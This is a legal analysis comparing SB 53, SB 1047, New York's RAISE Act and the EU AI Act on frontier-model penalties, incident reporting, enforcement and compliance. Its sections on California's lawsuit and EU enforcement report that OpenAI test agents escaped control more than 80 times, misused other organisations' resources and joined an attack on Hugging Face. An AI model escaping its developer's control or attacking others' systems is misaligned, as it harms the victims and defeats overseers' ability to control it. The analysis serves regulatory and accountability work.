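The drafters may have exempted small companies from the penalty on purpose, since SB 53's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But this startup isn't behind the frontier, and it already has to follow the law's requirements. Exempting it from the penalty saves it money only if it breaks the law. A legislature could instead set a lower maximum and tie it to training cost, as SB 1047 did. At 0.1% of that cost, the startup would owe up to $278,000.

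Until then, California's attorney general could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a court can treat a violation of another statute as unfair competition, which carries its own penalties and injunctions. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so such a suit should work against a startup that hides an incident. The startup would argue that the legislature deliberately spared companies of its size. No court seems to have decided the question.

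### What California accuses OpenAI of

California used the Unfair Competition Law in its first major case over a frontier AI incident. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI removed protections from its models during experiments while assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests. Weeks before the attack, it allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

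The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The California Attorney General's office served a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

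OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said it had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would keep sharing information. That is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas, and a judge may have to decide how much OpenAI must hand over. SB 53 has no penalty for an incomplete answer, whereas in the EU the Commission could fine a company for one, up to the same 3% limit.

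### Why the suit isn't built on SB 53

California's suit against OpenAI rests on unfair competition and public nuisance law. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention SB 53, even though that law covers companies like OpenAI. *California v. OpenAI*, a guide by the compliance firm Digital Compliance Bureau, describes the case as enforcement without an AI statute. SB 53 could still support the case, because the state can use a violation of it to show that a practice was "unlawful".

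The attorney general hasn't publicly explained the choice, but the older laws have clear advantages. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for an injunction, and Boone reports that Bonta wants one, along with any profits from the risky practices. A claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack would also have to overcome OES's view that it wasn't reportable. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking "its own internal policies", but SB 53 penalises only a failure to follow the published framework, which covers catastrophic risks and might not include a policy on isolating test environments.

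SB 53's ban on misleading statements fits the allegations better. If the state could prove that OpenAI misrepresented how it managed catastrophic risk, each misleading statement could cost the company up to $1 million. OpenAI would answer that it made the statements in good faith or that they concerned ordinary cybersecurity.

News reports differ on what the state is asking for. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, writes that the state seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's caption lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". Giving up profits is a form of equitable relief, unlike damages, which would compensate victims such as Hugging Face for their losses.

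### What OpenAI could have to pay

Digital Compliance Bureau reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. This is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the Unfair Competition Law has no overall limit, and courts have counted violations generously. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted roughly 240,000 misleading communications as separate violations and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each.

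The table applies three possible counts to one OpenAI defendant. The last number is invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| **A loss of control during testing** | 80 | $200,000 |
| **An agent that joined the Hugging Face attack** | 700 | $1.75 million |
| **A Californian who saw a misleading safety claim** | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The state therefore has good reason to emphasise what OpenAI told the public, because the penalties for careless testing alone might not cover its legal costs. But the state would have to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead ordinary people, and OpenAI could argue that few of its users read about its test environments.

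The public nuisance claim could also be expensive. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean air or safe streets. A court can order whoever caused it to remove the danger or pay for its removal. After ten California cities and counties sued over lead paint, a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a clean-up fund. An appeals court narrowed the order in 2017, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

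The state has to show a continuing danger. In the lead paint case, the paint was still on the walls, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. This is presumably why the state stresses the 80 incidents in its complaint and argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk. OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since. If a judge accepts that they work, there may be little left to abate, although the state could still collect penalties for past conduct.

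Florida sued OpenAI before California did, also without using a frontier AI law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state sued in June under its consumer protection law and for negligence, product liability and public nuisance, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

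These suits weaken the complaint that SB 53's penalties are too small, since a state can seek larger ones under other laws. But they also make a developer's liability less predictable. A developer can estimate from SB 53 what a late incident report could cost, but nobody knows yet whether an escaped test agent would bring a $2,500 penalty or add to a total in the billions.

### Who else can sue

None of the four texts expressly lets members of the public sue over a breach of its safety rules, so private plaintiffs have to rely on other laws. Under SB 53, actions for penalties can be "brought only by the Attorney General", and S8828 states that it creates no private right of action.

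Private plaintiffs in California may be able to use SB 53 indirectly. The state's supreme court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that a private plaintiff can base an "unlawful" practice claim under the Unfair Competition Law on a statute that doesn't itself allow private suits, unless the legislature has ruled this out. SB 53's restriction may not block such claims, because it applies to "a civil penalty described in this section", and private plaintiffs can't collect penalties under the Unfair Competition Law anyway. They can get an injunction or their own money back. But they must have lost money or property because of the violation, and few people lose money because a developer failed to publish a transparency report.

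Four advocacy groups are testing how far the Unfair Competition Law can go. On 12 November 2026, four days before the state's suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups argue that the companies admit their technology could be catastrophic, don't fully understand it and have no reliable way to control it. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want to halt further development.

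The groups may be able to show a loss of their own. In 2023 the state supreme court let the California Medical Association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The remedy is a bigger obstacle, because a judge would have to stop five of the world's leading AI developers on the basis of a general ban on unfair practices. The companies will probably argue that such a large decision belongs to legislators, who considered a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases in SB 1047 and ended up with SB 53. The groups can reply that SB 53 preserves other legal duties and doesn't declare dangerous models lawful. That should help them keep the case going, but it doesn't make a complete halt likely.

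Injured people have more conventional claims. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a February order, groups several suits against OpenAI from Los Angeles and San Francisco for joint handling. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, are suing for wrongful death and defective design, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) makes similar product liability claims and adds claims for negligence and under the Unfair Competition Law.

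These cases concern harm to individual users, far below any threshold in SB 53, but they may settle whether an AI model is a "product". If it is, a victim who proves that a defect caused the injury doesn't also have to prove that the developer was careless. Victims of a larger disaster could then use the same rule, and the developer could owe them far more than $1 million.

### Blaming someone else

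Under section 1427 of RAISE as amended, nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. This changes little, because the state can penalise a developer for reporting an incident late or failing to follow its framework without proving that any harm occurred, let alone who caused it. At most, the developer might use the argument to persuade a judge that the violation was less severe.

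The clause is more relevant to a victim's negligence suit. Suppose a software company buys access to a model, removes the instructions that keep it away from live equipment and connects it to a water plant, where the model injures 60 people. The developer can argue that the software company caused the harm. Negligence law already allows that argument without section 1427, so the clause only prevents victims from claiming that the RAISE Act removed it.

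SB 1047 would also have let a developer make this argument, but would have barred it from using a contract to shift its liability under the bill to the software company. New York's act has no such limit, so a developer can use its terms of service to make business customers cover its legal costs, and small customers will have little power to refuse.

The word "factor" could matter more than the rest of New York's clause. A developer might argue that the responsible factor was the model itself, acting in a way nobody intended. A separate California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or show that someone else was at fault. New York's clause doesn't rule out the autonomy defence, but it doesn't make it valid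 either.

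## How the state laws compare with the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate the risks those models create. This requirement is closer to SB 1047 than to the two enacted laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The table lists the closest state provision for each main EU rule.

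| EU rule | Nearest state text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Full duties above 10^25 operations, whatever the revenue** | SB 1047 | SB 1047's threshold is ten times as high |
| **Heavy modification makes a company a provider** | SB 1047 | The EU's cut-off depends on the original model |
| **Proceed only if risks are acceptable** | SB 1047 | A regulator enforces the EU rule; SB 1047 needed a court |
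| **Written risk framework** | SB 53 and RAISE as amended | The EU regulator gets the full text |
| **Report on each model** | SB 53 and RAISE as amended in timing, SB 1047 in content | The EU's report is far more detailed |
| **Incident reports** | SB 1047 | EU deadlines run from 2 to 15 days |
| **Outside evaluation** | SB 1047 | SB 1047's auditors check compliance, not the model |
| **Power to restrict or recall a model** | SB 1047 | SB 1047 needed an injunction |

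### Two tiers of models

A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks, under the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took at least 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Some models below that figure also qualify and some above it don't, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A model that only forecasts the weather probably doesn't qualify. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $139,000, so this lower tier includes many companies that none of the state texts covers.

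The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 total operations. The Commission can also place a model trained with less computation in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation, whereas changing SB 53's threshold requires a new statute. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments that mainly affected other parts of the Act, left the 10^25 figure unchanged. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postponed rules for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

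The EU's lower threshold covers some models that the state laws miss. A distilled student model that took 5×10^25 operations to train is in the EU's upper tier, but it isn't a frontier model under SB 53 or RAISE as amended. An efficient model such as Kimi K3 is also in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A recital to the EU's Act also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53's cumulative rule doesn't mention.

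The drawback is that 10^25 operations now cost only about $14 million. The chairs of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be in the upper tier. Their statement, printed with the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria, or give providers a fast way to contest the presumption. The EU's AI Act already lets a provider argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities even though it passes the compute threshold, which no state text allows.

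The EU rules apply regardless of a developer's revenue. The startup with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 2×10^26 operations has the full set of EU duties, as it would have had under SB 1047, although the Code lets small companies report in less detail. Open-source developers are exempt from some documentation duties in the lower tier, but CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

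### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was trained with 10^26 operations, the cut-off is 3.3×10^25, almost the same as SB 1047's 3×10^25. But the EU's cut-off rises with the original's training compute, while SB 1047's is fixed. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, the EU's cut-off is 3.3×10^26. That much compute costs about $463 million, compared with about $42 million for the amount in SB 1047.

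A company that modifies a model often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original. The guidelines then use fixed thresholds, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Reaching the first threshold costs about $4.6 million, so the retailer that spends $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model is not a provider, but it could become one if it spent $5 million. A company can face a much lower threshold just because its supplier keeps the training compute secret. Still, the fixed thresholds give a company in Airbnb's position a number to compare its own compute with, which SB 53 doesn't.

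Under the EU rules, a company that modifies a lower-tier model has to document only its own changes, but one that modifies a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties and must notify the Commission. SB 53 and RAISE as amended are far more lenient. On a plain reading, they count only the modifier's own computing, and they apply only if it exceeds 10^26 operations. A coding startup that spends $10 million improving a Chinese frontier model could therefore have full EU duties and none in California or New York.

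### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act's definition of systemic risk has no equivalent of SB 53's 50 casualties or $1 billion. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The Code names four risks that companies must always assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
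- humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The EU's cyberattack category includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so it covers human hackers who follow a model's instructions. SB 1047 also covers them, but SB 53 and RAISE as amended don't. On loss of control, the two newer state laws are closer to the EU's rules, because their definition includes a model that evades its developer or user. None of the state texts has anything like the EU's manipulation category.

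Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and public mental health. This requirement covers more dangers than any state definition, but developers can't know in advance exactly how much they have to examine.

### The Code's cycle of assessment and mitigation

Article 55 of the Act requires upper-tier providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It gives little detail on how. The Code supplies a procedure, which a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market:

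1. The company identifies the systemic risks and develops scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, and estimating the probability and severity of harm.
3. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it has set and justified in its framework, allowing a safety margin for errors.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or withholds it, and then assesses the risks again.

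For the four named risks, the acceptance criteria must include measurable capability levels, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also run lighter tests at set points during development and keep monitoring the model after release.

The lax lab from the earlier comparison would fail at the second step. Its short questionnaire isn't a "state-of-the-art" evaluation, and the Code requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could. The lab would also have to justify its threshold, which treats a model as safe unless the model can build a biological weapon without human help. Under SB 53, the lab can simply choose that threshold.

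The careful lab promised four weeks of testing and ran one. The Code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate time for most evaluations, so the lab departed from the Code as well as from its own framework. But breaking a promise in the framework doesn't automatically violate the Act. The lab could try to show that its excellent safeguards still met Article 55, which the lax lab couldn't do. The EU rules therefore treat the more dangerous company more severely, as SB 1047 would have.

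### SB 1047's duty with SB 53's paperwork?

The EU system can be described as combining SB 1047's duty of care with the documents SB 53 requires, and the comparison with SB 1047 is mostly right. A provider must actually reduce risk, and a weak plan is not a defence. The Code's rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk is much like SB 1047's ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. The Code's "state of the art" standard also resembles SB 1047's comparison with other developers.

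The two duties differ in who sets the standard. Under SB 1047, a judge would have decided what was reasonable, whereas under the Code the company first defines what is acceptable and the AI Office then judges whether its justification is good enough. The Code's approach gives the company more certainty at the start but also gives the regulator more influence, because most disputes will probably end in negotiation rather than in court.

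Like SB 53, the Code requires a framework and a document for each new model, but it differs in who sees the framework. The company must have the framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. SB 53 and RAISE as amended require the company to publish the framework itself, but don't provide for the state to see what the company redacted.

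The EU's Model Report also contains much more than an American transparency report. Among other things, it must include:

- a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

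The second item resembles SB 1047's compliance statement, which required an executive to address the risk that the company's protocol wouldn't be enough. A sentence reporting that tests "found no significant increase in risk" might satisfy SB 53, but it would fall far short of what the Code requires.

A company must normally send the AI Office its report by the day of release. The Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. This is the best of the four designs for informing the regulator, but SB 53 and RAISE as amended are better for informing the public. A summary of OpenAI's framework, for example, might have left out the sentence behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

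### Incident deadlines by type of harm

The Code's deadlines start when a company learns, or suspects with "reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved in an incident. New York's deadline has a similar trigger, a reasonable belief. The table assumes that each event increased the risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 requires, and that the model didn't deceive its developer. It leaves out the 24-hour warnings that both enacted state laws require when an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

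| Event | EU Code | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model irreversibly disrupts a power grid, $700 million in damage, nobody hurt** | 2 days | 72 hours | No report | No report |
| **Thieves steal model weights, nobody hurt** | 5 days | 72 hours | No report | No report |
| **Developer loses control of a model, which kills someone** | 10 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
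| **Developer loses control of a model, which seriously injures someone** | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York's reporting deadline is shorter than the EU's once someone has been killed or injured. But the EU sets its shortest deadlines for attacks on infrastructure and thefts of weights, which the two enacted state laws often don't cover. In the earlier example, where weights are stolen on Monday 1 March 2027, the EU report is due on Saturday 6 March, two days before the thieves attack the hospitals. New York's report is due on 12 March and California's on 24 March.

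The Code also allows the first report to be incomplete, because a company knows little in the first few days. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 and RAISE as amended permit a developer to send more information later but do not require it.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the five-day category, since the Code expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI's failure to report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software.

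### When outsiders must test a model

The Code requires a company to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more dangerous than one that has already passed. Its scores on relevant tests must be no higher, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must have no other reason to expect greater danger. The second is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

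A company could abuse the second exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Code limits this by requiring companies to give evaluators adequate time, computing power and access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must be financially independent of the company, although the company still chooses them.

After release, the company must give other independent researchers free access for further tests. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against researchers who follow the rules.

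Of the three bills, SB 1047 comes closest to the Code's requirement for outside evaluation, because it required developers to undergo an outside audit. The Code mentions external auditors only as an option, so neither SB 1047 nor the Code requires both an outside audit and an outside evaluation. SB 53 and RAISE as amended only require large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

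### Copyright, downstream firms and other duties the states leave out

Every provider in either tier must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE have no such rules, although since January 2026 a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data.

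Providers must also give technical information to companies that build products on their models. A firm that makes a tutoring app, for example, needs to know what the underlying model can and can't do before it releases the app to children. SB 53's transparency report includes a little of this information, such as the model's languages and intended uses, but nothing written for engineers. Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's standard form for technical documentation and its separate chapter on copyright.

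A provider based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative there. The nearest equivalent is New York's disclosure statement, which names contacts for official questions.

### Companies that did not sign the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the AI Office by other means that it meets the Act's mandatory duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

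A company that refuses to sign the Code can design its own tests and reports, but it has to persuade the regulator that they are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code and explain any gaps, so in practice the Code is the benchmark even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information.

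Refusing to sign the Code could matter most for incident reporting. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its effects, such as death, serious damage to property or irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The Code also lists cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, which the Act's definition leaves out. If thieves stole a non-signatory's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the company could argue that it had nothing to report, as it could under SB 53.

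### The AI Office's powers over models

Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, and order corrective measures. It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the company complies when its documents don't settle the matter. It can then request safeguards, or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a company that refuses can be fined.

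The EU can do all of this without a court order. SB 1047 came closest to giving a state similar powers, since it would have let the attorney general demand the full safety protocol and ask a judge for an injunction. OES and DIGIT have no comparable powers. The EU's powers are limited, though. A recall, like a shutdown under SB 1047, can't reach downloaded copies, and a company that withdraws a model from Europe can keep selling it in the United States.

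Staffing is another limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. The evaluation unit was still far larger than New York's DIGIT, which announced its first full-time employee two months later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

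The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that upper-tier providers got extra questions about Article 55. In October, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that it later asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed.

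Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The European Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is that both companies' incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", focused on putting products on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

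The Commission holds that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one such run as the same model. The Commission therefore has a fairly strong case that the duties cover OpenAI's research model if it came from the same run as a product OpenAI sells in Europe, but a much weaker one if it came from a new run and OpenAI never sold anything based on it. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic also recognised that they should manage risk during development, but their signatures can't extend the Act itself.

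SB 53 clearly applies to unreleased frontier models, but its definition of an incident may not cover the Hugging Face attack. The EU's rules have a category that fits the attack, but they may not apply to the model.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, recalling a research model that no customer uses would achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

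## What one compliance programme can cover and what must be done separately

A large developer that sells its models in California, New York and Europe must comply with SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two state laws are so alike that one set of public documents can serve both. New York's registration and most EU filings must be done separately, and Congress could still override the state laws.

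### What New York copied

SB 53 defines 12 terms for its rules on developers, and the New York State Senate's S8828 repeats all 12, changing little except the way it writes numbers and cross-references. S8828 also repeats the ten subjects of a frontier AI framework in the same order, the 11 items in a large developer's transparency report, and the four facts an incident report must contain. The example of "wildfire forecasting and prevention" in its findings also comes from California's text.

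Morrison Foerster's client alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical. They are nearly identical, and a company can write one framework for both states if it meets New York's extra "in detail" requirement. Cooley also concluded in March 2026 that a single compliance programme for both states was feasible.

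### The differences that remain

The table sorts the main differences by their effect on a large developer covered by both laws.

| Effect | Difference | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| **New York is stricter** | Incident reports due in 72 hours, not 15 days | Works to New York's deadline |
| **New York is stricter** | Framework must give detail | Writes one detailed framework |
| **New York is stricter** | DIGIT must agree to any summary schedule other than quarterly | Asks DIGIT before changing the schedule |
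| **New York is stricter** | Up to $3 million for later violations, not $1 million | Nothing extra |
| **New York adds a duty** | Disclosure statement and annual costs | Files and pays separately |
| **California adds a duty** | Anonymous reporting channel and notices for safety staff | Runs these for covered employees |
| **Wording only** | Framework describes how a company "handles" risks, not how it "approaches" them | Probably nothing |

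Gluck also suspects the last difference has no practical effect. Only New York's rule on internal-use summaries lets the state influence the schedule, although Cooley treats the states' rules as matching.

California requires companies to have a reporting channel for employees, and New York's RAISE Act doesn't. At least once a quarter, the company must share employees' reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it doesn't have to share a report with anyone the report accuses. A company could open the same channel to its New York staff.

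SB 53 blocks local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if a California city or county adopted them in 2025 or later. S8828 has no such clause, so New York City might try to add its own rules.

### One company's year

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue has signed the EU Code and sells its models in both states and in Europe. The table covers this company through 2027.

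| Date | Event | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 January** | RAISE takes effect | Nothing new | Disclosure statement on file | Nothing new |
| **31 March** | First quarterly summary | Summary to OES | Same summary to DIGIT | No quarterly filing |
| **19 April** | Company approves a material change to its framework | Publish by 19 May, with a justification | Same document, same deadline | Full text to the AI Office by 26 April |
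| **15 June** | Company releases a new model | Transparency report by 15 June | Same report | Model Report by 15 June |
| **4 October** | Company loses control of a model, which seriously injures a warehouse worker | Report by 19 October | Report by 7 October | Report by 19 October |

The quarterly summary is the easiest item to share between California and New York. A company might prefer to send one every six months, to match the EU's usual schedule for updating Model Reports. If DIGIT refuses that schedule, the company must still write quarterly summaries for New York, so sending fewer to California would save almost no work.

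The EU deadline for the framework change comes first. The company can meet all the deadlines at once by publishing the new framework and its justification on 26 April. It still needs two versions of the framework, because the AI Office receives the full text and the public may get a redacted one.

When the company releases the model, one transparency report satisfies both California and New York. Both states accept a longer document, so the company could publish a redacted version of its EU Model Report, adding any missing items such as the supported languages. It will probably write a separate public report instead, because the Model Report includes plans for the next six months that would be useful to competitors.

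The company must report the October incident by 7 October to meet New York's deadline, and it can send the same factual account to all three authorities by then. It must explain separately why the event qualifies under the state definition and under the EU's. After that, only the EU requires further updates and a final report. For a theft of model weights that hurt nobody, only the EU's five-day deadline would have applied.

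Over the year, the company sends California five confidential documents: four summaries and an incident report. It sends New York the same five documents and the disclosure statement, so complying with the second state's law takes little extra writing.

### One framework or several

California and New York can each penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so if the company uses one framework everywhere, both states can also enforce any promise it adds to satisfy the EU. For example, a company might promise 20 business days of testing for every model, because the Code treats that as appropriate, and then test one model for only 15. The AI Office might accept a good explanation, but each state's attorney general could still seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

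A cautious lawyer might therefore suggest writing a short framework for the American public and a detailed one for the AI Office, as the Code doesn't require the company to publish the detailed one in full. But the detailed document would also meet the definition of a framework in both state laws. An attorney general could argue that it is the company's real framework and that the company broke the law by not publishing it.

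Developers have organised their documents differently. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a general safety policy that is older than SB 53. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and described it as covering that law and other regulatory requirements. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

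Anthropic uses one document for several laws but separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. This makes it easier for the company to set ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one. The separation may not be complete, because a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk can also fit the legal definition of a framework. A misleading statement about following that policy could also break the ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk.

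### When a federal rule can replace a state report

Both laws contain a clause that could reduce duplicate incident reporting. It works in three steps:

1. OES or DIGIT adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document.
2. A developer declares to that office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The developer then counts as complying with the state's incident-reporting rule as far as it meets the federal one.

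The federal standard must have reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The statute requires both conditions, although Morrison Foerster joins them with "or". A developer that misses the federal deadline violates state law. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, the state office must withdraw the designation.

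Each state compares the federal rule with its own, so the two states could reach different results. A federal rule with a ten-day deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours, so OES could designate it but DIGIT probably could not. The company would then still have two rules to follow, the federal one in California and the state one in New York.

Even if both states designated the same rule, only New York would still require a copy of each report. Cooley describes New York's clause as mirroring California's, which overlooks this difference.

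Following a designated federal rule satisfies only the states' incident reporting requirements. The developer must still publish a framework and transparency reports and send both states its internal-use summaries.

Neither state gives the same credit for following EU rules. A framework must cover how the developer incorporates international standards, so the developer can include the Code's procedures in it. But reporting an incident to the AI Office doesn't excuse the developer from reporting it to OES or DIGIT.

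Neither California nor New York seems to have designated a federal standard as of early December 2026. New York's power to do so takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. Congress hasn't passed a general incident-reporting law for frontier models, so there is no obvious candidate. A designated standard doesn't have to be binding, because both laws accept guidance documents. Federal agencies could create one without Congress.

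### The executive order against state AI laws

A valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. President Donald Trump wants to use preemption against state AI laws. His executive order of December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and creates an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy, according to Spangler. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

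The order doesn't suspend SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a president can't repeal a state statute. To block either law, the task force would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The task force doesn't seem to have sued over either one.

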